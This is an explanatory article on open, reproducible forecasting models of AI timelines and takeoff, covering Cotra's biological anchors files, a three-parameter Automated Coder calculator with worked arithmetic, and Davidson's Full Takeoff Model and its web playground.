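# Interactive, open and reproducible quantitative models of AI futures

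## What makes a forecasting model open, interactive and reproducible

A forecasting model of artificial intelligence uses equations and input numbers to produce a forecast, such as the year in which AI systems will be able to do all of a company's programming. Many of these models are compute-centric, meaning that they tie AI ability to computing power and how efficiently algorithms use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares them with expert surveys and with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. In early 2026, the compute-centric models and the markets forecast that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level, would arrive in the 2030s. The latest large survey of researchers gave a median forecast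 of 2047 for a similar milestone.

Unlike a survey answer, a forecasting model includes the calculations behind its prediction, and since 2020 some forecasters have published theirs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with the number of operations the brain performs per second and predicted human-level AI for 2010. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 refined the comparison with the brain. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added an account of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some work to far exceeding human ability. The research group Epoch AI built GATE, a model of economic growth under automation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published one model with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a successor, the AI Futures Model, that December. Outsiders can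 open some working part of each of these models, but how much they can do with it varies a good deal, and words like "open" and "transparent" tend to obscure these differences.

### The forms of release

Spreadsheets are the most familiar form. A reader can click on a cell to see its formula, or change a number and see the totals update, but the logic is scattered over many cells with short labels. A notebook combines text, code and output in one document, so a reader can follow the argument and rerun it one step at a time. A code repository is a folder of program files with a history of their changes, usually hosted on GitHub.

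Models published as code repositories take the most work to run, and few policy analysts will do it. To run Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the program that implements Davidson's equations, a user must download the repository, install the supporting software with a tool called Poetry, copy an online spreadsheet of inputs, make the copy public, and type a command that includes the copy's web address.

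A playground is a web page where readers can change a model's inputs and see new results without installing anything. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* announced a playground for the Full Takeoff Model. The same site includes ready-made analyses, an interactive description of the mathematics and a link to the repository. A model can therefore be published in several forms at once, for readers willing to spend different amounts of time on it.

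Ordinary spreadsheets are also weak for forecasting because each cell holds one number. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) describes two ways people handle uncertain inputs. They enter the average as if it were exact, or they multiply all the worst cases together and then all the best cases. Both habits mislead. If three independent inputs each have a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding their high value, the chance that all three do so is one in 8,000, so a "best case" built that way is very unlikely to happen.

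Ozzie Gooen built a web tool for calculating with uncertain numbers and launched it with the post *Guesstimate*. The tool looks like a spreadsheet, but a cell can hold a range, entered as a 5th and a 95th percentile, and the software carries the uncertainty through every formula. Gooen meant people to share their models publicly, and the comments under the launch post include an early example of a reader checking one. The reader opened a model that estimated a British politician's influence, thought the final range looked too narrow, and suspected that the cause was two inputs the author had entered as exact numbers.

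Squiggle does the same job in text. It is a small programming language released by the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where Gooen works. *Announcing Squiggle Early Access* demonstrates it by estimating the number of piano tuners in New York. The model gives the city's population as "8.1M to 8.4M", which means its author is 90% confident that the figure lies in that range. Because a Squiggle model is plain text, its author can keep it on GitHub with a record of every change, which Guesstimate did not offer at launch. Squiggle's makers say they build free tools because publishing a model achieves little if readers must buy expensive risk-analysis software to open it. They warn that Squiggle has bugs and should not be trusted for nuclear power plants.

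### Four properties that come apart

Public code, public inputs, adjustability and reproducibility are easy to run together, since a good release has them all. They are separate properties.

The Full Takeoff Model's code is public, so anyone can read it, although a developer warns at the top of the repository's front page, "I don't recommend looking at the code right now." The forecast's numbers are in a separate online spreadsheet, whose address the user must supply. If someone deleted that spreadsheet, nobody could use the public code to rerun Davidson's forecast.

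A forecaster can publish a model's inputs, the numbers it assumes, without publishing its code. The basis for those numbers may also stay private. For example, the AI Futures Project estimates that AI currently speeds up coding by 2x, based partly on a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

A model is adjustable when readers can change its parameters, the input numbers that its user or author must choose. A model with sliders may still lack the other properties, for example if it runs on a server whose code readers cannot see. Some slider settings may also give unreliable results. In the documentation for GATE, Epoch AI warns that the model's predictions become unreliable for certain parameter ranges because of optimisation errors, in which the software fails to find the right solution to the model's equations.

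A model is reproducible if someone else can run the same code on the same data and get the same result. It can be reproducible without being open. An auditor with access to a hospital's confidential records, for example, can rerun an analysis exactly even if the public can see neither the records nor the program. A public, adjustable page can also fail to be reproducible. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project changed whose parameters its website loaded first, as *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains. A reader who returned to check a forecast date they had written down would have found a different one, even though the equations were the same. By August the project's links to its forecasts named the forecaster and the date.

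The standard reference on reproducibility is the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. If researchers share their data and code, a rerun should give the same results, often to the last digit. A replication can fail even when the original study was sound, because nature varies and samples differ. The committee also warned that exact reproduction does not show a computation to be correct, because a program with an undetected error will produce the same wrong number when it is rerun.

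Forecasts fit the definition of replicability awkwardly because nobody can collect new data from the future. The nearest equivalent is for a second team to check the result by rebuilding the model from its written description or by approaching the same question with its own model. Agreement is stronger evidence when the second attempt is more independent. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that three methods of estimating the date of full coding automation gave similar answers. This is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

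### A model small enough to work by hand

One of those three methods has a simplified version with only three parameters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a post on the project's blog, describes this version and links to a web calculator that runs it. The post describes the calculator as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote most of it from plain-language requests. The calculator forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

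Let *u* be the present speedup, so that *u* = 2 means AI makes a company's programmers twice as fast. A speedup of 1 means no help at all, so the contribution of AI is the excess, *u* − 1. The model assumes that this excess doubles every *D* months. After *t* months it has grown to (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*D*). Let *U* be the speedup at which full coding automation has arrived. Setting the grown excess equal to *U* − 1 and solving for *t* gives the wait:

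*t* = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates are *u* = 2, *D* = 5 months and *U* = 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Step by step, the speedup is 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty, and it passes 20x soon afterwards. Twenty-one months from the middle of August 2026 is May 2028, the same date the calculator gives. A reader can therefore reproduce the model's result by hand.

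Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound for the present speedup. It is the low end of the 1.04x to 1.2x range found in a study by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks those figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the other end, responses to an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 averaged 4x.

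The doubling time has a similar history. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a twelvefold increase in the excess over 1x, which implies a doubling about every two months. The later survey, however, concerned Mythos Preview, an unusually strong AI system, and Lifland and colleagues get about 3.5 months after correcting for its lead over Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower. The end point of 20x is also a judgement, lowered from the 32x that the full AI Futures Model gives in its median case.

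The formula shows how much each of these judgements matters. The wait is proportional to *D*, so taking the correction at face value and using 3.5 months cuts it from 21 months to about 15. The end point matters much less: 32x in place of 20x adds under four months. The wait is very sensitive to the present speedup, *u*, when *u* is near 1, because halving its excess over 1 adds a full doubling time, and a tiny difference in measurement can halve it. The wait is about 44 months if AI makes programmers 4% faster (*u* = 1.04) and about 33 months if it makes them 20% faster (*u* = 1.2, the top of METR's range).

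A parameter set is a full list of one named person's choices, such as Kokotajlo's three numbers. Lifland and Halstead have their own sets. A web page also needs default settings, which are the values it uses until the visitor changes them. If a calculator opens at 2, 5 and 20, most casual visitors will remember the result for those values, "May 2028".

### One run or many

The May 2028 date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median, so it doesn't show the spread of possible dates. Monte Carlo simulation does. The forecaster gives a range for each parameter, and the computer draws a random value from each range, runs the model, records the answer and repeats this thousands of times. The sorted answers give a median and percentiles that show how wide the uncertainty is. Guesstimate did this with about 5,000 samples per calculation. For the Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI published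 an analysis of 10,000 samples, treating the "conservative", "best guess" and "aggressive" values of each input as percentiles of a distribution, with the best guess at the 50th and the other two at the 5th and 95th. Random draws differ from one session to the next, so two runs of the same model will give slightly different results unless the author fixes the sequence of random numbers in advance.

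When several parameters are uncertain, the median of all those runs can differ from the output at median parameters. The two are equal when only one parameter is uncertain and the output always rises or always falls as that parameter grows. AI Futures Project notes that the two figures sometimes differ significantly in its own models.

The calculator is simple enough to show why. Keep *U* at 20. Suppose the present speedup is equally likely to be 1.04, 2 or 4, and the doubling time equally likely to be 3.5, 5 or 10 months, the 10 being an invented slow case. There are nine combinations, with these waits in months:

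| Present speedup | *D* = 3.5 | *D* = 5 | *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 27 |

The output at median parameters is the 21 months in the centre. The median of all nine waits is 27 months, which puts the median forecast about half a year later, in November 2028. The beliefs and equations are the same in both cases, but the slow values lie further from the middle than the fast ones, and more of the combinations give waits longer than 21 months. The mean is later still, at about 32 months, because of the single 89-month wait.

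The result also depends on whether the parameters are correlated. If a large present speedup always went with a short doubling time, only three of the nine cases could occur, with waits of 9, 21 and 89 months, and the median would again be 21. Users of the Full Takeoff Model can set such correlations in the input spreadsheet, but headline accounts of a forecast leave out this kind of setting.

Even a carefully simulated median may not be what the forecaster believes. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's published median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, six months earlier than the calculator's date. His median is an all-things-considered forecast, which means it adjusts for what a model leaves out. It starts from the full AI Futures Model, in which the doubling time shortens as coding automation spreads.

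### What publishers hope for and what critics fear

The people who publish these models hope that readers will check the work, disagree with it precisely and build on it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* presents modelling as a way to weigh many considerations explicitly instead of all in one's head, admits that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses, and invites readers to substitute their own. A sceptic who thinks the forecast is too early can use the three-parameter calculator to show that setting the present speedup to 1.04x alone adds 23 months. Sarma and colleagues also want institutions independent of the AI companies to stress-test the influential models, as happens in climate science. Critics worry that equations make guesses look more authoritative than they are. In *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures* (Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues),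 the journal's editors caution modellers against hiding behind an appearance of scientific rigour. They write that "models are not magic", and that putting numbers on assumptions about the future does not turn them into knowledge of it. A related fear is that readers will take the defaults for the answer. It has some basis, since several newspapers reported the date on the AI Futures Model's opening page as Kokotajlo's view when the page was using Lifland's parameters.

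## The biological anchors notebook and spreadsheets

Ajeya Cotra released her forecast of AI progress in September 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), a short post on the web forum LessWrong, linked to a public Google Drive folder, and she invited feedback. She warned that the report might contain errors, that many of its numbers were still changing and that its conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She asked people not to spread it too widely and preferred that nobody post its key charts on Facebook or Twitter.

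The report runs to more than 200 pages, including appendices. Cotra published it with a Python notebook and a set of spreadsheets. The notebook estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, and the spreadsheets estimate when somebody could afford that much. Cotra supplied conservative and aggressive inputs alongside her best guesses. Her best guess for the cost of the largest training run of 2025 was $1 billion, and her conservative figure was $300 million. Ought, a non-profit research lab, connected Cotra's model to Elicit, its forecasting platform, so that readers could see other people's estimates for the same parameters.

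### What the files calculate

Cotra's report forecasts transformative AI, which she defined in an interview about the report (Filan, 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*) as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. The files forecast something narrower, the year in which a developer could afford the computation to train one AI system with that effect. Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*, divides the problem into how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when that amount will be affordable.

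Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. The question has several reasonable answers, so she used six, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. She measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train.

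| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-like processing power, learning from tasks of one second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many adjustable connections as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
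| Medium-horizon neural network | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes all the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept back the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Summaries of the report disagree about two of these weights. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, but Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, lists Cotra's settings as 20% and 15%. The table follows Hobbhahn because he was editing the notebook and so had more reason to copy its settings exactly.

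The lifetime anchor is the easiest to follow. Cotra's middle estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a person's brain has performed roughly 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood. Cotra assumed that artificial learners would be a few hundred times less efficient than natural ones, which raises the figure to nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. She then raised it again, because that figure implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing AI system trained with about 10²³ FLOP, would already have been transformative.

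The three neural network anchors get most of the weight. Each multiplies the computation a network does per second of experience by the number of seconds of experience it needs. Cotra assumed that the network computes at ten times the brain's rate, in case artificial networks are less efficient. The amount of experience depends on the network's size and on what she called the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. Reading a sentence is enough if the task is to answer a true-or-false question about it, but if the task is to run a research project, it may take months. Cotra considered this length the largest uncertainty in the report. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary by her colleague Karnofsky, reports that technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of the analysis.

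Three trends determine which training runs are affordable. In the 2020 spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it levels off. Better algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra based the ceiling on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

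A reader can roughly reproduce the result for 2050 by hand. By then prices have halved ten times, so a dollar buys 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending has reached its ceiling, about half a trillion dollars if the American economy grows 3% a year. The largest affordable run is therefore about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every three years, that run is equivalent to one about 320 times larger at 2020 efficiency, or roughly 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is enough for the lifetime anchor, most of the short-horizon and genome anchors, and about half of the medium-horizon anchor. Adding the corresponding weights gives 5 + 20 + 10 + 15 = 50%.

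The published figure for 2050 is about 47%. The hand calculation comes close to this even though it ignores the spread within each anchor and Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. It would give 45% if the short and long horizons swapped weights, as in Epoch AI's summary.

The full calculation gives a probability of about 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, which avoided suggesting too much precision.

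### Other people's inputs

Readers of the files could change the weights, the horizon lengths, the assumed efficiency relative to the brain, and every starting value and growth rate in the three trends. A reviewer commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines* urged everyone to do this and argued that the structure assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is scarcer than computing power can raise the training requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with a forecast of data collection.

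The best-documented rerun used forecasts from a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, held by the Forecasting Research Institute. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions resembled Cotra's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' median answers into a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet and left the anchors unchanged.

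| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run, mid-2020s | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median year | 2050 | about 2090 |

Spending explains most of the forty-year gap. In the hand calculation, the largest training run of 2050 costs about $500 billion. With the superforecasters' numbers, it costs less than $300 million and each dollar buys about an eighth as much computation, so the run uses about 15,000 times less computation before accounting for differences in algorithms.

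The superforecasters did not believe the spreadsheet's result either. With their inputs it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer in a survey at the end of the tournament was 3.75%. They had answered questions about chip prices and training budgets without being asked to accept the anchors. Some of their answers were also poor. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data, and by 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than the median forecast for the end of 2024.

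Hadshar also found that the files do not record part of the method. Cotra had used her judgement to lower published rates of algorithmic progress, because researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined tasks. She gave her reasons but no rule for the correction, so nobody could apply the same one to the superforecasters' number. Hadshar guessed a factor of 1.7 and found that it made little difference to the output.

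The tournament had no question on the training requirement, which Hadshar's follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, describes as a very important driver of the results. Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed it. Cotra assumed a network ten times as computationally demanding as the brain, while he assumed about a third of the brain's rate. He also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and he cut the weights on the evolution and genome anchors to 3% and 1%. He expected prices to fall a little more slowly, which made the median later, but his changes together moved it from 2052 to 2036. A more aggressive set of inputs gave 2032.

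Hobbhahn published a third parameter set as his "independent impression", with a median of 2041. To allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out, he adjusted the anchor weights until the distribution looked right to him, and he told readers to ignore the weights themselves. The weights therefore don't explain the forecast, because he chose them to fit it. He said so openly, and readers could not have worked this out from the spreadsheet alone.

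Other researchers reused the structure. Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model on its compute framework. In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model that replaces the anchors with scaling laws (measured relationships between a network's training computation and its performance). *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's default median as 2036. The defaults extrapolate past trends and do not represent the considered view of Epoch AI's staff.

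### What readers found in the inputs

Several criticisms depended on the published numbers. One concerns the assumption that artificial learners are a few hundred times less efficient than the brain. Cotra's evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as the energy use of a graphics chip. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although the number was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020. His comment reached a wider audience through Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* in 2026, more than five years after Cotra's release. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and had reviewed the report at length, had not seen the point before and wondered whether everyone had missed it.

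Cotra's estimate of training data also drew criticism. It relied on a 2020 result in which the amount of data grows more slowly than the size of the network. In 2022 a study of an AI system called Chinchilla found that the two should grow in proportion, and Cotra took this as a reason to expect a somewhat higher requirement. Commenters under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that discovering a more efficient way to train networks could hardly delay transformative AI. They disagreed because Cotra fixes the size of the network by reference to the brain and then works out how much data it needs, while someone who fixes the level of performance would treat the same discovery as a reason for earlier dates.

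Some reviewers doubted the way Cotra combined the anchors. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and Open Philanthropy later added his review to a public folder. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticizes the report's "ecumenical" approach, which keeps all the rival hypotheses and averages them. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that the resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and concludes that the report should not reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

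None of these reviews or reruns reported a wrong formula or a bug in the code. This is only limited evidence that the formulas and code are correct, since Hadshar and Hobbhahn both worked from Cotra's own files, and Hobbhahn warned that he might have modified the code incorrectly. People did find faults in the inputs and upkeep. For example, one reader could not open the Guesstimate model that the report links to.

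### Trends or biology

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the biology hardly matters because the model's conclusion follows from the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, will continue. If it does, somebody will eventually be able to afford almost any computation requirement, even one based on evolution. The argument rests on the model's own numbers, in which the 78% probability by 2100 depends on a dollar buying about ten million times more computation than in 2020. If a dollar bought only about 900 times more, the probability would be 52%, and with no improvement it would be 34%.

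These numbers are also part of the reply. Seven factors of ten add 44 percentage points, or roughly six points each, and the increase is fairly even, as expected when the probability is spread over about twenty factors of ten. A tenfold gain from spending or algorithms would have the same effect as one from cheaper hardware.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's retrospective of February 2026, answers that continued progress in hardware is one background assumption among many, and that the model is still useful for calculating when the trends meet the requirement. Alexander accepts the broader point that an elaborate model can depend mainly on one or two inputs. He also reports that dropping every anchor except a human brain working on tasks of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The hand calculation is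 consistent with this, since the affordable run passes the medium-horizon median at about 2050. But this holds only for the middle of the forecast, because the 8% chance by 2030 comes from the lowest anchors and would almost disappear without them.

The biological anchors are used to estimate how much compute is needed to train transformative AI, and the trends determine how soon that requirement is met. Removing the extreme anchors leaves the estimated requirement about the same, whereas Hobbhahn's change to the brain comparison reduced it thirtyfold.

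Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method, partly because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, an objection that changing the spreadsheet's settings could not address. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report is a tool for informing forecasts and does not produce an all-things-considered one. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the report on similar grounds while conceding most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised.

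### Cotra's revision and the record since

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at 15%. The main reason was that she now thought an AI system that could automate most of AI research would be enough, whereas she had previously pictured one that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee. This also made it more plausible that training on shorter tasks would suffice.

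She corrected her 2020 estimate of how much computation a dollar buys. It was based on an ageing chip, the V100, whose successor was two to three times better value. She had also used public rental prices, although large companies pay two to three times less, and had assumed that developers used a third of a chip's capacity when they were approaching half. Together these made the estimate almost ten times too low. Each factor of ten is worth six percentage points, so the correction comes to about six. In the other direction, a downturn in the technology industry made her doubt that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

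The new dates were Cotra's personal probabilities, and readers checked them for consistency. One noted that 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050 added almost 4 percentage points a year for four years and then only 1 point a year. Cotra replied that spending could not keep rising so quickly if the boom failed to produce transformative AI, but said she would probably adjust the numbers if she thought about them longer.

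By 2026, the forecasts' inputs could be compared with what had happened. Alexander's retrospective draws on John Crox's 2025 review, which used Epoch AI's measurements to assess Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, meaning training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Their forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. The largest error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, not the 30% or so they had assumed.

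Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, that her estimate relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and that she expected many readers to change it. That study found that the compute requirement halved every 16 months, and she lengthened this to between 2 and 3.5 years. Hobbhahn used a shorter halving time in his rerun, and a commenter on her 2022 update asked whether she still held to 2.5 years, having heard that newer data suggested about one year. Nostalgebraist had praised her openness about how little time she gave to some inputs, and complained only that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

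When Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. In that model AI speeds up AI research, an effect missing from Cotra's, so the result does not show exactly what her spreadsheet would have given. Her spreadsheet gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. In 2022, Hobbhahn had identified one reason for such confidence. Cotra gave the training requirement a wide distribution but entered the price and algorithm trends as single numbers, so the forecast did not reflect her doubts about them.

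## The Full Takeoff Model and its web playground

Tom Davidson, who like Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which chips and algorithms improve faster as AI systems take over some of the research. Cotra had fixed those rates of improvement in advance. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the model to estimate how long takeoff would last. Epoch AI wrote the program, ran the simulations and built the playground at takeoffspeeds.com.

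Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task is weighted by the wages people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the switch within a year, whether or not they do. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since workers receive roughly half of its $100 trillion output. Davidson acknowledges in the full *Takeoff speeds report* that most of these quantities can't yet be measured directly, which makes the forecast hard to check over time.

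### From training runs to automated research

The simulation advances in steps of time and repeats one cycle of calculations at each. It begins with the world's largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" means the efficiency of training algorithms, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add.

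The model then converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP would be enough for all cognitive tasks and one of 10³² FLOP for a fifth of them. The ratio between these figures, 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap.

For the effect of automation on output, Davidson borrowed a formula from economics. Suppose AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks in some line of work and matches what people produce on each of the others. The workers move to the remaining tasks, so total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*). If companies then run far more AI systems than there were workers, output rises further, but the tasks that still need people hold it back. Even with unlimited AI, the boost cannot exceed

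1 / (1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/*ρ*)

where *ρ* is a negative number that sets how tightly the human tasks limit everything else. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and 1.95.

According to the site's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the program uses a separate formula of this type for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In each formula, people and AI can't do some of the tasks. Only equipment can do these, or in software research, computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

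The last step turns research into better hardware and software. Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics, in which progress depends on all the research done so far and each improvement is harder to find than the last. When he fitted it to past data, each doubling of cumulative hardware research led to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, he used 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative spending on software research grows 25% a year, algorithms then improve by about 31% a year and double in efficiency every 2.2 years. Better software, better chips and a richer economy make the next training run larger, and the cycle repeats.

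Davidson set the growth of investment by hand. It speeds up at what he calls the "wake up", when AI can readily automate enough tasks for companies and governments to recognize its value.

| Input | Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|
| Training compute for all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| Effective FLOP gap from 20% to 100% | 10,000× |
| Share of tasks that triggers the wake-up | 6% |
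| Growth of labour and equipment in hardware research | about 4% a year before wake-up, 17% after |
| Growth of labour in software research | about 20% a year before wake-up, 25% after |
| World spending on AI computation after wake-up | doubles about every 3 years |

### How long the gap takes to cross

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for a gap of 10,000 is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2. If two more jumps of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of tasks to performing all of them, the gap is 300 × 300, or nearly 10⁵. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% bigger is associated with about five more IQ points, which Davidson extrapolates, "heroically" in his word, to 120 more points for a brain ten times bigger. An AI system scaled up to match might need 100 times more training compute. That comparison treats ability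 as a single scale, but AI systems are often far better at some tasks than at others, which would widen the gap. Davidson thought any gap from 10 to 10⁸ was plausible.

He first estimated the crossing time with a toy calculation in which AI does no research. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year while developers can still move a larger share of the world's AI chips into the biggest run, then about 2.5-fold a year once that share stops rising. The rising share covers roughly one factor of ten, and the other three take about eight years at 2.5-fold a year. If the gap were 100, only one factor of ten would remain after the share stopped rising, and the crossing would take two or three years. Halving the number of factors of ten therefore shortens takeoff by about two-thirds.

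At median parameters, the full model, still without automation, gives 12 years, because it includes bottlenecks that the toy calculation ignores. Switching automation on cuts this to five years, with full automation in 2044. The median of the Monte Carlo runs is shorter, about three years, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI rejected draws which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Wide gaps often implied this, so the typical gap fell from 10,000 to about 2,000. Second, the runs allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins.

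### What the site contains

Visitors to the playground can enter the training requirement, the gap, the returns to research, the growth of investment before and after the wake-up, and how easy research is to automate. They can also load a preset such as the best-guess scenario. The site gives Davidson's reasons for his preferred values. It opens with graphs of software, hardware and spending over time, followed by tables of results. Davidson recommends trying the playground before reading his report, even the summary. He directs readers who know growth economics to the mathematical description, where they can click on parts of a diagram to see the equations behind them.

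Epoch AI also posted four finished analyses. One compares scenarios side by side, and its code runs nine of them, combining conservative, best-guess and aggressive inputs with short, middle and long timelines. Two others are Monte Carlo simulations that differ in their assumptions about the training compute needed for full automation. The main one takes its range from biological anchors, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP, and the alternative has a median of about 10³¹ FLOP.

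| Percentile | Year of full automation, main version | Takeoff in years, main version | Year of full automation, lower requirement | Takeoff in years, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 0.8 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 | 2033 | 1.7 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054 | 6.1 |

The takeoff figures leave out runs that do not reach full automation by 2100. The percentiles for dates and for lengths come from separate rankings of the runs, so a row does not describe a single possible future.

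Davidson adjusted these results by eye to get his own forecast, because the model has no sudden jumps in ability and ignores delays in training and deploying AI systems. His median is still three years, but his 10th percentile falls from 0.8 years to 0.3 and his 90th rises from 12.5 to 20.

The remaining analysis ranks the inputs. Epoch AI moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value, held the others at best guess, and recorded how much the length of takeoff changed. Davidson draws this order from it:

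| Rank | Input |
|---|---|
| 1 | Training compute needed for full automation |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap |
| 3 | Loss of efficiency when more researchers work in parallel |
| 4 | Returns to software research |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work |
| 6 | How much the unautomated tasks hold research back |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run |

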